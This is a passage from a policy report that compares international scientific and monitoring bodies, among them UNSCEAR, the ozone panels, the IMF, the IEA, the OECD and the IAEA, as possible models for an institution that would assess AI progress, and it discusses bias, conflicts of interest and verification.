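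Politics still affected the committee's work. When it was finishing its first report in 1958, the Soviet side wanted the report to call for an immediate end to nuclear tests. Most members refused because they thought that decision belonged to governments. The agreed report nevertheless said that ending radioactive contamination from tests would benefit human health, a conclusion unwelcome to governments with testing programmes. The members also disagreed about whether very small doses of radiation cause leukaemia. They gave estimates for both possibilities so readers could see how much depended on the answer.

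UNSCEAR's main protection against conflicts of interest in those years was the rivalry between its American and Soviet members. Many of its scientists worked for their countries' atomic energy programmes, but an American who played down fallout, or a Soviet scientist who exaggerated it, would have had to persuade colleagues from the other side. This works less well when the rivals share an interest. Most large members of UNSCEAR have nuclear power stations, and critics have accused the committee of understating the harm from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Experts who work on its reports now declare their interests, but governments still choose the national representatives.

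The first report took about two and a half years, and the second came out in 1962. UNSCEAR claims some credit for the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, though they continued testing underground. Its reports gave both blocs a common set of figures, but public protests and fear after the Cuban missile crisis were probably at least as important. UNSCEAR's influence on radiation safety is easier to trace, because its estimates underlie the dose limits that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends and that most national regulators follow in some form.

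UNSCEAR still exists, with 31 member states and a small secretariat in Vienna. It reports to the General Assembly every year, but its major studies take longer. It published its full study of the Fukushima accident in 2014, three years after the accident. That may be soon enough to estimate cancers that will appear over several decades, but it would be too late for ministers deciding whether to evacuate a town.

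### The ozone layer: industry on the panel

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. At first it required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans. The treaty also required its members to review the controls at least every four years on the basis of expert assessments.

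Separate panels assess the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics. Scientists write the scientific assessment and agree on its summary among themselves. Governments then negotiate the treaty's rules, so a delegate who dislikes a finding has to argue against acting on it because they can't remove it from the assessment.

The panel on technology and economics has to answer questions that university scientists often cannot, such as whether a factory could clean circuit boards without CFCs, how soon, and at what cost. The people who can answer them work for the companies that make or use the chemicals, so the panel appoints many of them to its technical committees, alongside experts from governments and universities.

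The committee on halons shows how this can help. Halons are gases that put out fires without ruining computers or aircraft, and fire-protection specialists had thought them indispensable. The committee examined how people used them and found that most of the gas was released in tests, training, leaks and accidents, and only a small part was used to fight fires. If users stopped wasting halons and recycled what they had in storage, they could cover their essential needs for years without new production. In 1992 governments agreed to end production in developed countries by the start of 1994.

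CFCs followed a similar course. In 1989 a technology panel concluded that the world could cut the main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. The next year, governments agreed to phase them out completely by then, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. Edward Parson's history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives the technology panels much of the credit for this speed.

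Industry experts have conflicts of interest that disclosure cannot remove. A company that relies on a chemical may exaggerate how hard it is to replace, and one that sells a substitute may exaggerate how easy it is. The panel's rules require members to act in a personal capacity, disclose their interests and stay out of some decisions that affect them. Mixing makers, users and competitors probably does more to limit bias, because each can recognise when the others are exaggerating.

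The committee on methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill soil pests, had a much harder time. Its members disagreed for years over whether growers had workable alternatives, and governments pressed for exemptions. In 2005, when developed countries were supposed to have stopped using the gas, the United States was still allowed to use more than a third of the amount it used in 1991.

Most of the large CFC makers could also expect to make money from the substitutes, which gave them a reason to tell the panels what was possible. A frontier developer that admitted its newest model was dangerous would have no substitute to sell. AI companies on a panel might therefore share their knowledge less candidly than the CFC makers did.

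The scientific panel reports every four years, but the technology panel reports every year and can take on urgent questions in between. In May 2018, researchers led by a US government laboratory reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although production should have ended worldwide by 2010. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The treaty's members asked the panels to investigate, and the technology panel examined the gas's probable uses. China questioned some of the estimates but began inspecting factories, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply. The first evidence came from one country's institution, but other countries could check it with their own instruments.

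## Forecasts from intergovernmental bodies: the IMF, the IEA and the OECD

The IPCC, UNSCEAR and the ozone panels mostly assess what researchers already know. An institution that analysed the course of AI would also have to make projections, which are easier to bias than reviews of existing research because nobody can check them until later. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has published economic forecasts for decades, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects world energy use, and in 2026 the OECD published scenarios for AI. Their records are the closest available test of whether an intergovernmental body produces unbiased projections.

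### How the IMF makes its forecasts

The IMF lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, and it monitors the economies of its roughly 190 members. Twice a year its *World Economic Outlook* gives forecasts of growth and inflation for almost all of them. Genberg, Martinez and Salemi (2014), in *The IMF/WEO Forecast Process*, describe how this worked at the time:

1. Economists at headquarters in Washington ran a model of the world economy, after colleagues told them about new policies, commodity prices and interest rates.
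2. They sent the results, with a common set of assumptions, to "desk" economists who each covered a particular country.
3. Each desk economist forecast her country's economy by whatever method she thought best, usually after talking to its officials.
4. Other staff added up the forecasts and looked for contradictions. One country's exports are another's imports, so if the forecasts together implied that the world would run a large trade surplus with itself, some desks had to revise theirs.
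5. The IMF's management made the final review. The Executive Board, which represents member governments, discussed the forecasts but did not formally approve them.

The whole process took about 80 days. Governments did not approve forecasts line by line, as they do with the IPCC, but they could influence them less formally. Genberg and colleagues acknowledge that a desk economist could face pressure if a government, or its representative on the Board, found her forecast implausible. Whether she changed it depended on how strongly each side held its view.

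### Do America's friends get kinder forecasts?

The United States is the IMF's largest shareholder. In 2008 it had about 17% of the votes, enough to block major decisions, which needed 85%. Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland (2008), in *The political economy of IMF forecasts*, tested whether countries close to the United States received overly favourable forecasts. They took the IMF's autumn forecasts for the following year, for up to 157 countries between 1999 and 2005, and subtracted the actual figures. They measured closeness by how often a country voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly, counting an abstention as half an agreement.

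Closeness mattered most for inflation forecasts when an election was near. In their more conservative estimate, voting and elections together changed the forecast error, in percentage points, by:

−3.2*V* + 5.8*E* − 11.1*VE*

*V* is the share of votes cast with the United States, and *E* is the share of the year that fell within the 12 months before a national election. A negative result means that the IMF predicted too little inflation, which would suit a government seeking re-election. When the whole year falls within that period (*E* = 1), the formula gives an inflation forecast 1.4 points too low for a country that votes with the United States half the time, and 2.9 points too high for one that does so a fifth of the time.

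The table compares the formula with what happened in five countries around elections.

| Country and year | Votes with the United States | Error the formula predicts | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2001 | 54% | −1.8 | −0.7 |
| Poland, 2000 | 54% | −1.8 | −4.6 |
| Peru, 2000 | 38% | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| Argentina, 2003 | 32% | +0.4 | +34.6 |
| Kenya, 2002 | 21% | +2.7 | +3.0 |

These are large errors. The IMF forecast 5% inflation for Kenya, and the actual rate was 2%. But Argentina had just been through a financial collapse, and voting explains almost none of the forecast error there.

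The evidence for growth forecasts is weaker. They were about 0.7 points more optimistic for a country that voted with the United States half the time than for one that did so a fifth of the time. But this result was only marginally significant, and it reversed in one check that excluded countries with poor credit ratings. A 2006 study by Dreher and others had linked temporary membership of the UN Security Council to easier IMF loans, but membership made no clear difference to either kind of forecast.

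Dreher and colleagues also found that countries owing the IMF more money received lower inflation forecasts. They call this "defensive forecasting", since predicting trouble for its own borrowers would embarrass a lender. They could not tell whether anyone had altered a particular forecast for political reasons, though IMF insiders had told them that staff do adjust the model's output. UN votes are a rough measure of friendship between governments, and research on IMF lending finds less certain evidence of favouritism when it uses other measures.

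The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reached a more favourable verdict in *The Quality of IMF Forecasts*, which covers forecasts from 1990 to 2011. The spring forecasts for the following year overpredicted growth by a median of 0.29 percentage points. The median overprediction was 6.27 points in recessions and zero outside them. Private forecasters surveyed by Consensus Economics made errors of similar size and pattern. The office concluded that the IMF had no consistent institutional bias but, like other forecasters, was bad at predicting recessions. It suspected that incentives played a part, because a desk economist who departs from the consensus has to justify herself, and predicting a recession that never arrives may harm her career more than missing one.

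This is compatible with what Dreher and colleagues found. If the IMF's forecasts were one point too favourable for America's friends and one point too unfavourable for the same number of other countries, the average error would be zero and the forecasts would pass a test for overall bias. A test for political bias has to check whether the errors vary with politics. Genberg and Martinez (2014), in *On the Accuracy and Efficiency of IMF Forecasts*, a background study for the evaluation, cite the finding about UN votes alongside another researcher's evidence that the IMF was too optimistic about some rich countries in election years. Moises Schwartz, who directed the evaluation office, reported that forecasts for countries receiving IMF loans were mostly unbiased but tended to be optimistic in high-profile cases with exceptionally large loans, as you would expect from defensive forecasting.

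National officials seem to trust the IMF's forecasts a good deal, however, though the IMF may not have fully earned that trust. In the evaluators' survey, 57% agreed that the forecasts were generally unbiased and 9% disagreed.

### A national forecaster

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has forecast the American economy since the 1970s. It works for Congress, whose two chambers jointly choose its director, so the president's officials cannot tell it what to predict. According to the CBO's own reviews, its forecasts have been about as accurate as those of private forecasters and the White House. Like the IMF, it can miss recessions. In January 2008 it forecast growth of 1.7% for that year, though a recession had begun the month before.

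The CBO covers a single economy, so its record can't show whether a national institute would treat other countries more fairly than the IMF does. It does suggest that a forecaster can be independent of ministers without being based abroad. In a 2011 study of official forecasts in 33 countries, the economist Jeffrey Frankel found that governments overpredicted growth by an average of 0.4 percentage points one year ahead and 1.8 points three years ahead. Chile avoided this optimism, and Frankel credited a rule that requires the finance ministry to take its key assumptions from panels of independent experts.

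### Forecasts and scenarios

Oil-importing countries founded the IEA in Paris in 1974, after Arab producers cut supplies and the price of oil quadrupled. Only members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, can join, and net oil importers must keep stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. China and India are therefore only associates, although they are among the world's largest energy users. Member governments fund the agency through compulsory and voluntary contributions. It had 32 members in February 2026, and the United States provided about 14% of its budget, according to Industrial Info's *US threatens to leave International Energy Agency over climate focused forecasts*.

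The IEA's yearly *World Energy Outlook* contains scenarios, which describe what would follow from certain assumptions, rather than forecasts of what the IEA expects. In the Carbon Brief article *IEA*, Evans (2026) explains the assumptions behind the three main scenarios in the 2026 edition. The table adds results from Down To Earth's *COP31*.

| Scenario | Assumption | Electricity's share of final energy use in 2035 | Warming by 2100 |
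|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | Governments do only what they have already put into law or practice | 28% | About 2.9°C |
| Stated policies | They also carry out firmly developed plans | 29% | About 2.5°C |
| Net zero by 2050 | They do whatever is needed to limit warming to 1.5°C | 35% | Below 1.5°C, after a peak of about 1.7°C |

For the scenario in the last row, the IEA starts from the target of net zero and works backwards to what would have to change. The scenario is therefore not a forecast of whether the world will reach net zero, and it could be sound even if nobody thought governments would make those changes.

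Scenarios are hard to judge for accuracy. If governments abandon a plan, the IEA can fairly say that its stated-policies scenario no longer applies. But it can also give that excuse when its model is at fault, as its record on solar power illustrates.

### Solar power

In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, and the IEA's reference scenario showed this rising to 244 GW by 2030, an average of 10 or 11 GW of new panels a year. The world installed about 17 GW in 2010 and passed 244 GW in 2016. By 2024 it was adding roughly twice that 244 GW in a single year.

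The main scenario in the IEA's 2010 outlook allowed for announced plans, but it still had solar reaching 180 GW in 2024, a level the world reached in January 2015. The IEA could defend its reference scenario by replying that it assumed no new policies and that governments then introduced generous subsidies, but this defence is weaker for the main scenario.

A better explanation is that the IEA's models didn't account for how growth in solar lowers prices and so leads to more growth. Panels have become around 20% cheaper with each doubling of the total ever made, so subsidies in Germany made panels cheaper for buyers in India, whose purchases lowered the price again. A forecast that assumes costs fall slowly and installations stay roughly level will be too low every year, even if its starting point is raised each time. The US Energy Information Administration, a national body, also repeatedly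 underestimated solar in its projections for the United States, so neither national nor intergovernmental status protected an institution from this mistake.

By 2025 solar panels were producing 2,723 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, according to IEA figures in Révolution Énergétique's *Le monde ne se décarbone pas assez vite*. That is about 8% of the world total of 32,402 terawatt-hours given in Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*. The IEA now projects that solar will overtake coal within a decade under stated policies.

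### American pressure on the IEA

The IEA's critics in Washington think it is biased in the other direction, towards clean energy. Before the new Congress met in January 2025, a Senate Energy Committee paper attacked the net-zero scenario and called for reforms. It argued that the scenario would concentrate oil and gas production in the countries whose behaviour had led the United States and others to found the IEA, and that the agency ignored this. The danger is real, but the IEA had pointed it out itself in 2021. In its first net-zero study, the OPEC countries' share of a shrinking oil market rises from 37% to 52%. In July 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the United States would either reform the IEA or leave it.

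That November the IEA brought back the current-policies scenario, which it had last used in 2019. Oil demand peaked around 2030 in the stated-policies scenario but kept growing until 2050 under current policies. The Trump administration wanted this sort of result, but that doesn't prove that pressure produced it. Governments often fail to carry out their plans, and the United States had just abandoned several of its own, so there was a reasonable case for showing what would happen if others did the same. Evans points out that the scenario also rests on a strong assumption, that every government will drop every plan it has not yet put into force.

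The dispute sharpened at a meeting of energy ministers in Paris in February 2026. *US threatens to quit International Energy Agency* (Le Gentil and Camut, 2026) reports that Wright complained the IEA was behaving like a "climate advocacy organization" and called the net-zero scenario "ridiculous". Two days later he gave the agency a year to drop its support for net-zero goals, according to Reuters' *Europe Recommits to Net Zero Emissions Despite US Threat to Leave IEA* (2026). European members played down the threat and restated their commitment to cleaner fuels. The IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, said the agency had not decided whether to keep the scenario.

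The IEA's November 2026 outlook contains all three scenarios, so by the end of the year American pressure had not removed the net-zero scenario, the one Wright most disliked. The pressure may have affected how much the IEA publicises it. Blackmon, who opposes net-zero policies, noted with approval in *The Real News In IEA's 2026 Global Outlook* that the press release never mentioned net zero. But the war with Iran had also closed the Strait of Hormuz and caused a severe energy shock that year, which would have drawn attention away from other subjects anyway. Wright's deadline expires in February 2027.

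If the United States left, the IEA would lose 14% of its budget, and the emergency oil releases it coordinates would be much weaker. In March 2026 it arranged the release of 400 million barrels from members' stocks, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran war energy shock to permanently reshape global energy sector, says IEA*. This emergency role gives Washington extra leverage over the agency's analysis, but also a reason to stay. The IMF has a similar problem because it lends to the countries it forecasts. An institution that only studied AI would have neither conflict, but a large member would lose less by leaving it.

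### The OECD's scenarios for AI

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues set out four scenarios for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (February 2026), in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The scenarios draw on recent trends, expert opinion and a trial version of the OECD's AI Capability Indicators. The indicators rate AI systems from 1 to 5 in nine areas, such as language, vision and social interaction, with 5 meaning roughly the full range of human ability.

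The work probably began with a survey of experts in August 2023. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) records that members of the group commented on the draft questions, which covered 131 possible benefits, risks and solutions. Hamish Hobbs, later the first author of the scenarios, told them how the OECD would use the answers to build scenarios. The group's members came from universities, companies and governments, a wider range than a ministry might choose for itself, but neither China nor India is an OECD member.

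Events since February have not settled which scenario is closest. METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate looks like acceleration. Naam's evidence that AI was improving much more slowly at real tasks inside OpenAI looks more like continued or slower progress. A stall in 2026 seems ruled out, but progress could still stall in 2028.

The range is wide partly because small differences in pace compound. If the time horizon of the best models doubled every four months for four years, it would grow about 4,000-fold, but if it doubled every eight months, it would grow only 64-fold. Nobody knows whether either pace can last that long, so a group that published a single projection would overstate what it knows. Solar power shows that it can also be a mistake to assume growth must soon level off.

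But a set of scenarios that runs from a stall to an acceleration is almost bound to include what happens, and a minister can't work out how much to spend preparing for each if all four are simply called plausible. Probabilities would help, and they would let outsiders score the OECD's forecast in 2030. Suppose the OECD had given a stall 10%, slower progress 20%, continued progress 40% and acceleration 30%. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds up the squared differences between each probability and the result, which is 1 for the scenario that happened and 0 for the others. The OECD would get 0.50 if progress continued, 0.70 if it accelerated and 1.10 if it stalled. Giving each scenario 25% would score 0.75 whatever happened. A single score would prove little, but a record of many forecasts would show whether the OECD did better than someone who knew nothing and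 gave every scenario the same probability.

Britain has its own scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science). Officials, the AI Security Institute and outside experts wrote them, and they also say that the scenarios are not predictions. They want British departments to use them as a shared starting point. The OECD's scenarios could serve the same purpose for several dozen governments, and the International AI Safety Report has already drawn on them. An international body therefore has the advantage of more users, but there is no obvious reason to think that the OECD's methods are better than Britain's.

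### What an international seat changes

An IMF economist who forecasts Kenya's growth does not answer to Kenya's finance minister, and that independence is very useful in a country with no equivalent of the US Congressional Budget Office. For AI, it would matter most in countries where the ministry that promotes the industry also employs the people who forecast its progress. But the United States is the largest contributor to the IMF, the IEA and the OECD, and most of the leading AI companies are based there. A forecaster who moved from Washington to the OECD would no longer take orders from an American minister but would still depend partly on American funding.

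Sharing the costs more evenly would reduce that dependence. It would not have improved the IEA's forecasts of solar power or the IMF's forecasts of recessions, because forecasters elsewhere were making the same mistakes. A record that outsiders can check helps with errors of method. Dreher and colleagues could look for favouritism only because the IMF had published yearly forecasts for each country that anyone could compare with the outcomes.

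## Inspection and monitoring: the IAEA and the test-ban organisation

The IMF works largely from governments' own figures. A government that wants nuclear weapons has a strong reason to report false figures, so most states have agreed to let the IAEA count uranium and plutonium, seal containers and install cameras on their territory. Trevor Findlay, who wrote the chapter on the agency in Microsoft's study, thinks no other arrangement intrudes as much on national sovereignty. If any international body can get evidence that states would rather hide, as premise 4 requires, the IAEA should be able to.

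### How the IAEA is run

Every member state has a seat in the General Conference, which meets once a year and in theory sets broad policy, but the 35-member Board of Governors holds most of the power. The countries with the most advanced nuclear industries sit on the Board almost permanently, and others serve two-year terms. The Board approves safeguards agreements and decides whether a state has broken one. No state has a veto, and most decisions need only a simple majority.

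The Board also appoints the Director General, with the General Conference's approval. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has held the post since 2019. He runs a secretariat of about 2,560 people from more than 100 countries, including roughly 200 inspectors.

According to Findlay, the IAEA's regular budget was about $420 million in 2022–23, some 36 times what Wallsten wants for his institution, and the United States pays up to a quarter of it. Richer members add voluntary contributions. IAEA (2025) put the cost of the extra monitoring that Iran had accepted, mostly under a 2015 nuclear deal, at €10.4 million a year, about as much as Wallsten's whole institution would cost. Voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million of that.

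The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation, and checks that they don't use it to make weapons. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953 as a sort of bank that would take nuclear material from advanced countries and supply it to others for peaceful use. The bank was never set up, but the agency kept the bargain behind it, and technical help is a reason for many developing countries to accept inspections.

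An agency that wants nuclear power to spread may be slow to notice its misuse. The US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the commission both promoted and regulated the nuclear industry. An AI body that helped poorer countries adopt AI might attract members in the same way, but it would have a reason to play down bad news about AI.

### Safeguards, step by step

Safeguards became compulsory for most states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. It recognises five states as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and obliges its other members to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The process works as follows:

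1. The state declares what nuclear material it has, where it is, and the design of the facilities that handle it.
2. The operator of each facility records the material that enters and leaves, and the state passes these accounts to the IAEA.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They count and weigh containers, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits.
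4. Analysts in Vienna compare the results with satellite images, published information and, in extreme cases, intelligence from member states.
5. If the state cannot explain a discrepancy, the Director General reports it to the Board, which can find the state in non-compliance.
6. The Board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at over 1,400 facilities, and the agency drew conclusions about 179 states.

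Governments bargain over the IAEA Board's resolutions, but they don't negotiate the Director General's reports line by line as they do the IPCC's summaries. A reader can therefore tell the secretariat's findings from the politics that follow.

The system treats countries unequally. The five nuclear powers accept safeguards only voluntarily. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, yet they can sit on the Board and judge states that did.

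Under an ordinary agreement, inspectors mostly visit places where the state has declared nuclear material. The Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997, requires a state to declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. It also lets inspectors visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice. Without the protocol, the agency may be able to confirm that declared material is where it should be, but it can say little about whether the state has undeclared material. Most states have adopted the protocol, but Findlay lists Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria among those that had not.

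### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make a first bomb. To check whether any is missing from a plant, accountants calculate the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Take an imaginary plant that handles several hundred kilograms of plutonium a year and whose measurements are typically wrong by 1% in either direction.

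| | Measured amount | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 50 kg | 0.5 kg |
| Receipts | 800 kg | 8.0 kg |
| Shipments | 790 kg | 7.9 kg |
| Closing stock | 54 kg | 0.5 kg |

The material unaccounted for is 50 + 800 − 790 − 54, or 6 kg. This could be most of the material for a bomb, or there may be no real loss. The four measurement errors partly cancel out, and if they are independent, their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 11 kg. Even at a plant where nobody had diverted any material, the accounts would often show 10 kg too little or too much.

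If the agency accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm at a plant where nothing has been taken, it has to ignore any shortfall below about 19 kg. A theft of 8 kg would then trigger an alarm only about 17% of the time. A theft would have to reach 37 kg, enough for more than four bombs, to have a 95% chance of being detected.

In 2003 Japan's government reported that it could not account for about 206 kg of plutonium from 25 years of reprocessing at its Tokai plant, about 3% of what the plant had separated. It later cut the figure to 59 kg after allowing for plutonium in the waste, radioactive decay and earlier overestimates. Nobody has shown that any of it was stolen.

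Better instruments and more frequent stocktaking help, but inspectors also need evidence that doesn't depend on weighing. A thief has to get the plutonium out of the building, and a camera or a broken seal may reveal this however inaccurate the accounts are. Inspectors can't use cameras or seals at a plant they don't know about.

### Iraq

Iraq had joined the NPT, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year. They checked the fuel for the site's research reactors and found it in order. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. The IAEA was right about the declared fuel, but anyone who took its findings as a judgement on Iraq's intentions would have been misled.

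After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to let inspectors go anywhere. Iraq still hid equipment, and the inspectors needed help from foreign intelligence to find it. That June, they used American intelligence to find a site near Fallujah, where they photographed trucks carrying away parts of enrichment machines while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. By the late 1990s the IAEA had uncovered most of the nuclear programme and dismantled it.

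Foreign intelligence could also discredit the inspectors who used it. A separate UN commission was searching for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's work as cover for spying on the Iraqi government. By the end of the year the UN had replaced the commission.

Inspectors went back to Iraq in November 2002, when the US government was claiming that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. In March 2003 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of this. He added that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States invaded less than two weeks later, and its own search afterwards found no revived programme.

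This is good evidence for putting analysts outside the control of any one government. ElBaradei publicly contradicted the IAEA's largest funder on a question central to its case for war, and he was right. Some analysts at the US State Department had similar doubts, but they recorded them in a classified document. His independence did not prevent the war, though, because the US government was free to ignore him.

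### North Korea

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, about 90 grams in 1990. It let inspectors take samples from its equipment at Yongbyon, perhaps without realising how much the samples could reveal.

Plutonium-241, one form of the metal, has a half-life of about 14 years and decays into americium. Purifying plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. About 5% of the plutonium-241 turns into americium within one year, and nearly 14% within three. The samples from Yongbyon had several ages, so North Korea must have separated plutonium more than once.

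The samples could not show how much plutonium North Korea had made in total. To find out, the inspectors needed to examine its nuclear waste, and American satellite photographs suggested that North Korea had disguised a waste store. In February 1993 the Board saw the photographs and called for a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. China opposed sanctions, and the Council only urged North Korea to cooperate.

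A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme in 1994. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and tested a bomb in 2006. Years before that test, the IAEA had detected from traces of dust that North Korea had made a false declaration, but it could not learn how far the declaration was from the truth without North Korea's consent.

### Iran since June 2025

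When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this. Weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90%. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA defines a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, as 25 kg of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. About 42 kg of uranium at 60% contains that much, so Iran had enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the uranium further.

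The day before the attack, the Board had found Iran in non-compliance, mainly because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections. Grossi told the Board that by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). But on 20 November the Board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran cancelled the agreement the same day.

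The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Since then, inspectors have had access only to the nuclear power station at Bushehr, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

The IAEA can still buy satellite images. In February 2026 they showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but they couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran disclosed just before the 2025 war. They were due to visit on the day the bombing began, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

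By November the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Western governments complained that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record that lets inspectors assume that what they measured last time is still there. If they return and find 300 kg, it may be very hard to tell whether the rest is under rubble or in a secret plant.

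Iran has reasons other than evasion for its refusal. The United States had bombed its facilities twice and was threatening to do so again, and a list of what had survived, and where, would help anyone choosing targets. Associated Press reports that Iran also raised concerns about the confidentiality of the IAEA's work after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argued that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Grossi has said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but he cannot stop the United States or Israel from doing so.

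On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that Russia, China and Niger voted against. After the Board referred Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council is unlikely to act this time, because Russia and China can veto any resolution. When it met in October, they voted against putting the subject on the agenda.

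### Why states share secrets

In Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA relied on intelligence that governments were willing to share. Governments often withhold intelligence because it can reveal its source. A sharp photograph shows how good a satellite is, and a detail that only six people knew may identify a spy.

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they argue that an international body can ease the dilemma if it can keep intelligence secret and still act on it. Inspectors could visit a suspected building and report what they found without revealing who had told them to look there. Carnegie and Carson collected data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and examined every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more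 of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

The cause is hard to establish because the agency's reforms followed both the discoveries in Iraq and the end of the Cold War, either of which could have made states more willing to share and less inclined to build bombs. But the mechanism is plausible, and it may give an international institution an advantage over a foreign government's institute.

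Carnegie and Carson also warn that governments with good intelligence can direct attention to their enemies and away from their friends by choosing which secrets to pass on. Other members can't easily check the evidence, because the agency has promised to protect it. An institution that studied AI would face the same problem if it accepted secret evidence about Chinese data centres from the United States, or about American ones from China. It would know more than if it relied on public sources, but readers in the accused country would have reason to doubt its findings.

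Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) applies the idea to trade and investment disputes, where the secrets often belong to companies. That is closer to AI, but a frontier developer that hands over its test results may be exposing itself, whereas a government that reports a rival's hidden plant is exposing someone else.

### The test-ban organisation

Another organisation in Vienna monitors the world for nuclear explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for a network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories, most of which are now running. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

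An underground explosion sends two main kinds of wave through the rock, one travelling at about 8 km a second and the other at about 4.5 km a second. If the slower wave reaches a station 97 seconds after the faster one, the explosion was about 1,000 km away. Three stations are enough for a rough location, which analysts refine with data from many more. They can often distinguish an explosion from an earthquake because an explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault.

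Radioactive gas can show that an explosion was nuclear, which seismic waves cannot do. Seismic stations recorded North Korea's third nuclear test, in February 2013, within minutes, but a station in Japan did not detect radioactive xenon until 55 days later.

The test-ban organisation sends its members the raw data and its own analysis, but the treaty leaves each state to make the final judgement about what happened. This suits countries that would never let an international official rule that they had broken the treaty. Governments can have their own seismologists redo the analysis, or use the organisation's if they have none.

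In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. He later explained that it had recorded two very small tremors, 12 seconds apart, which were too weak for the organisation to identify their cause from the data. The organisation couldn't settle the dispute, but it gave both sides the same measurements.

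The network still relies on the countries that host its stations. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site killed several people and released radiation, and within days some of Russia's monitoring stations stopped sending data. A Russian official said that sending the data was voluntary.

The treaty has never come into force because it requires 44 named states to ratify it. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have not done so, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The organisation therefore works provisionally and cannot carry out on-site inspections. Findlay concludes that an AI agreement should not give any single country a veto. That is sensible advice for a treaty with rules to enforce, but the monitoring network has collected and shared data for decades without the treaty in force, so a body that only monitors and analyses may be able to start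 much sooner.

### Computing power and copied software

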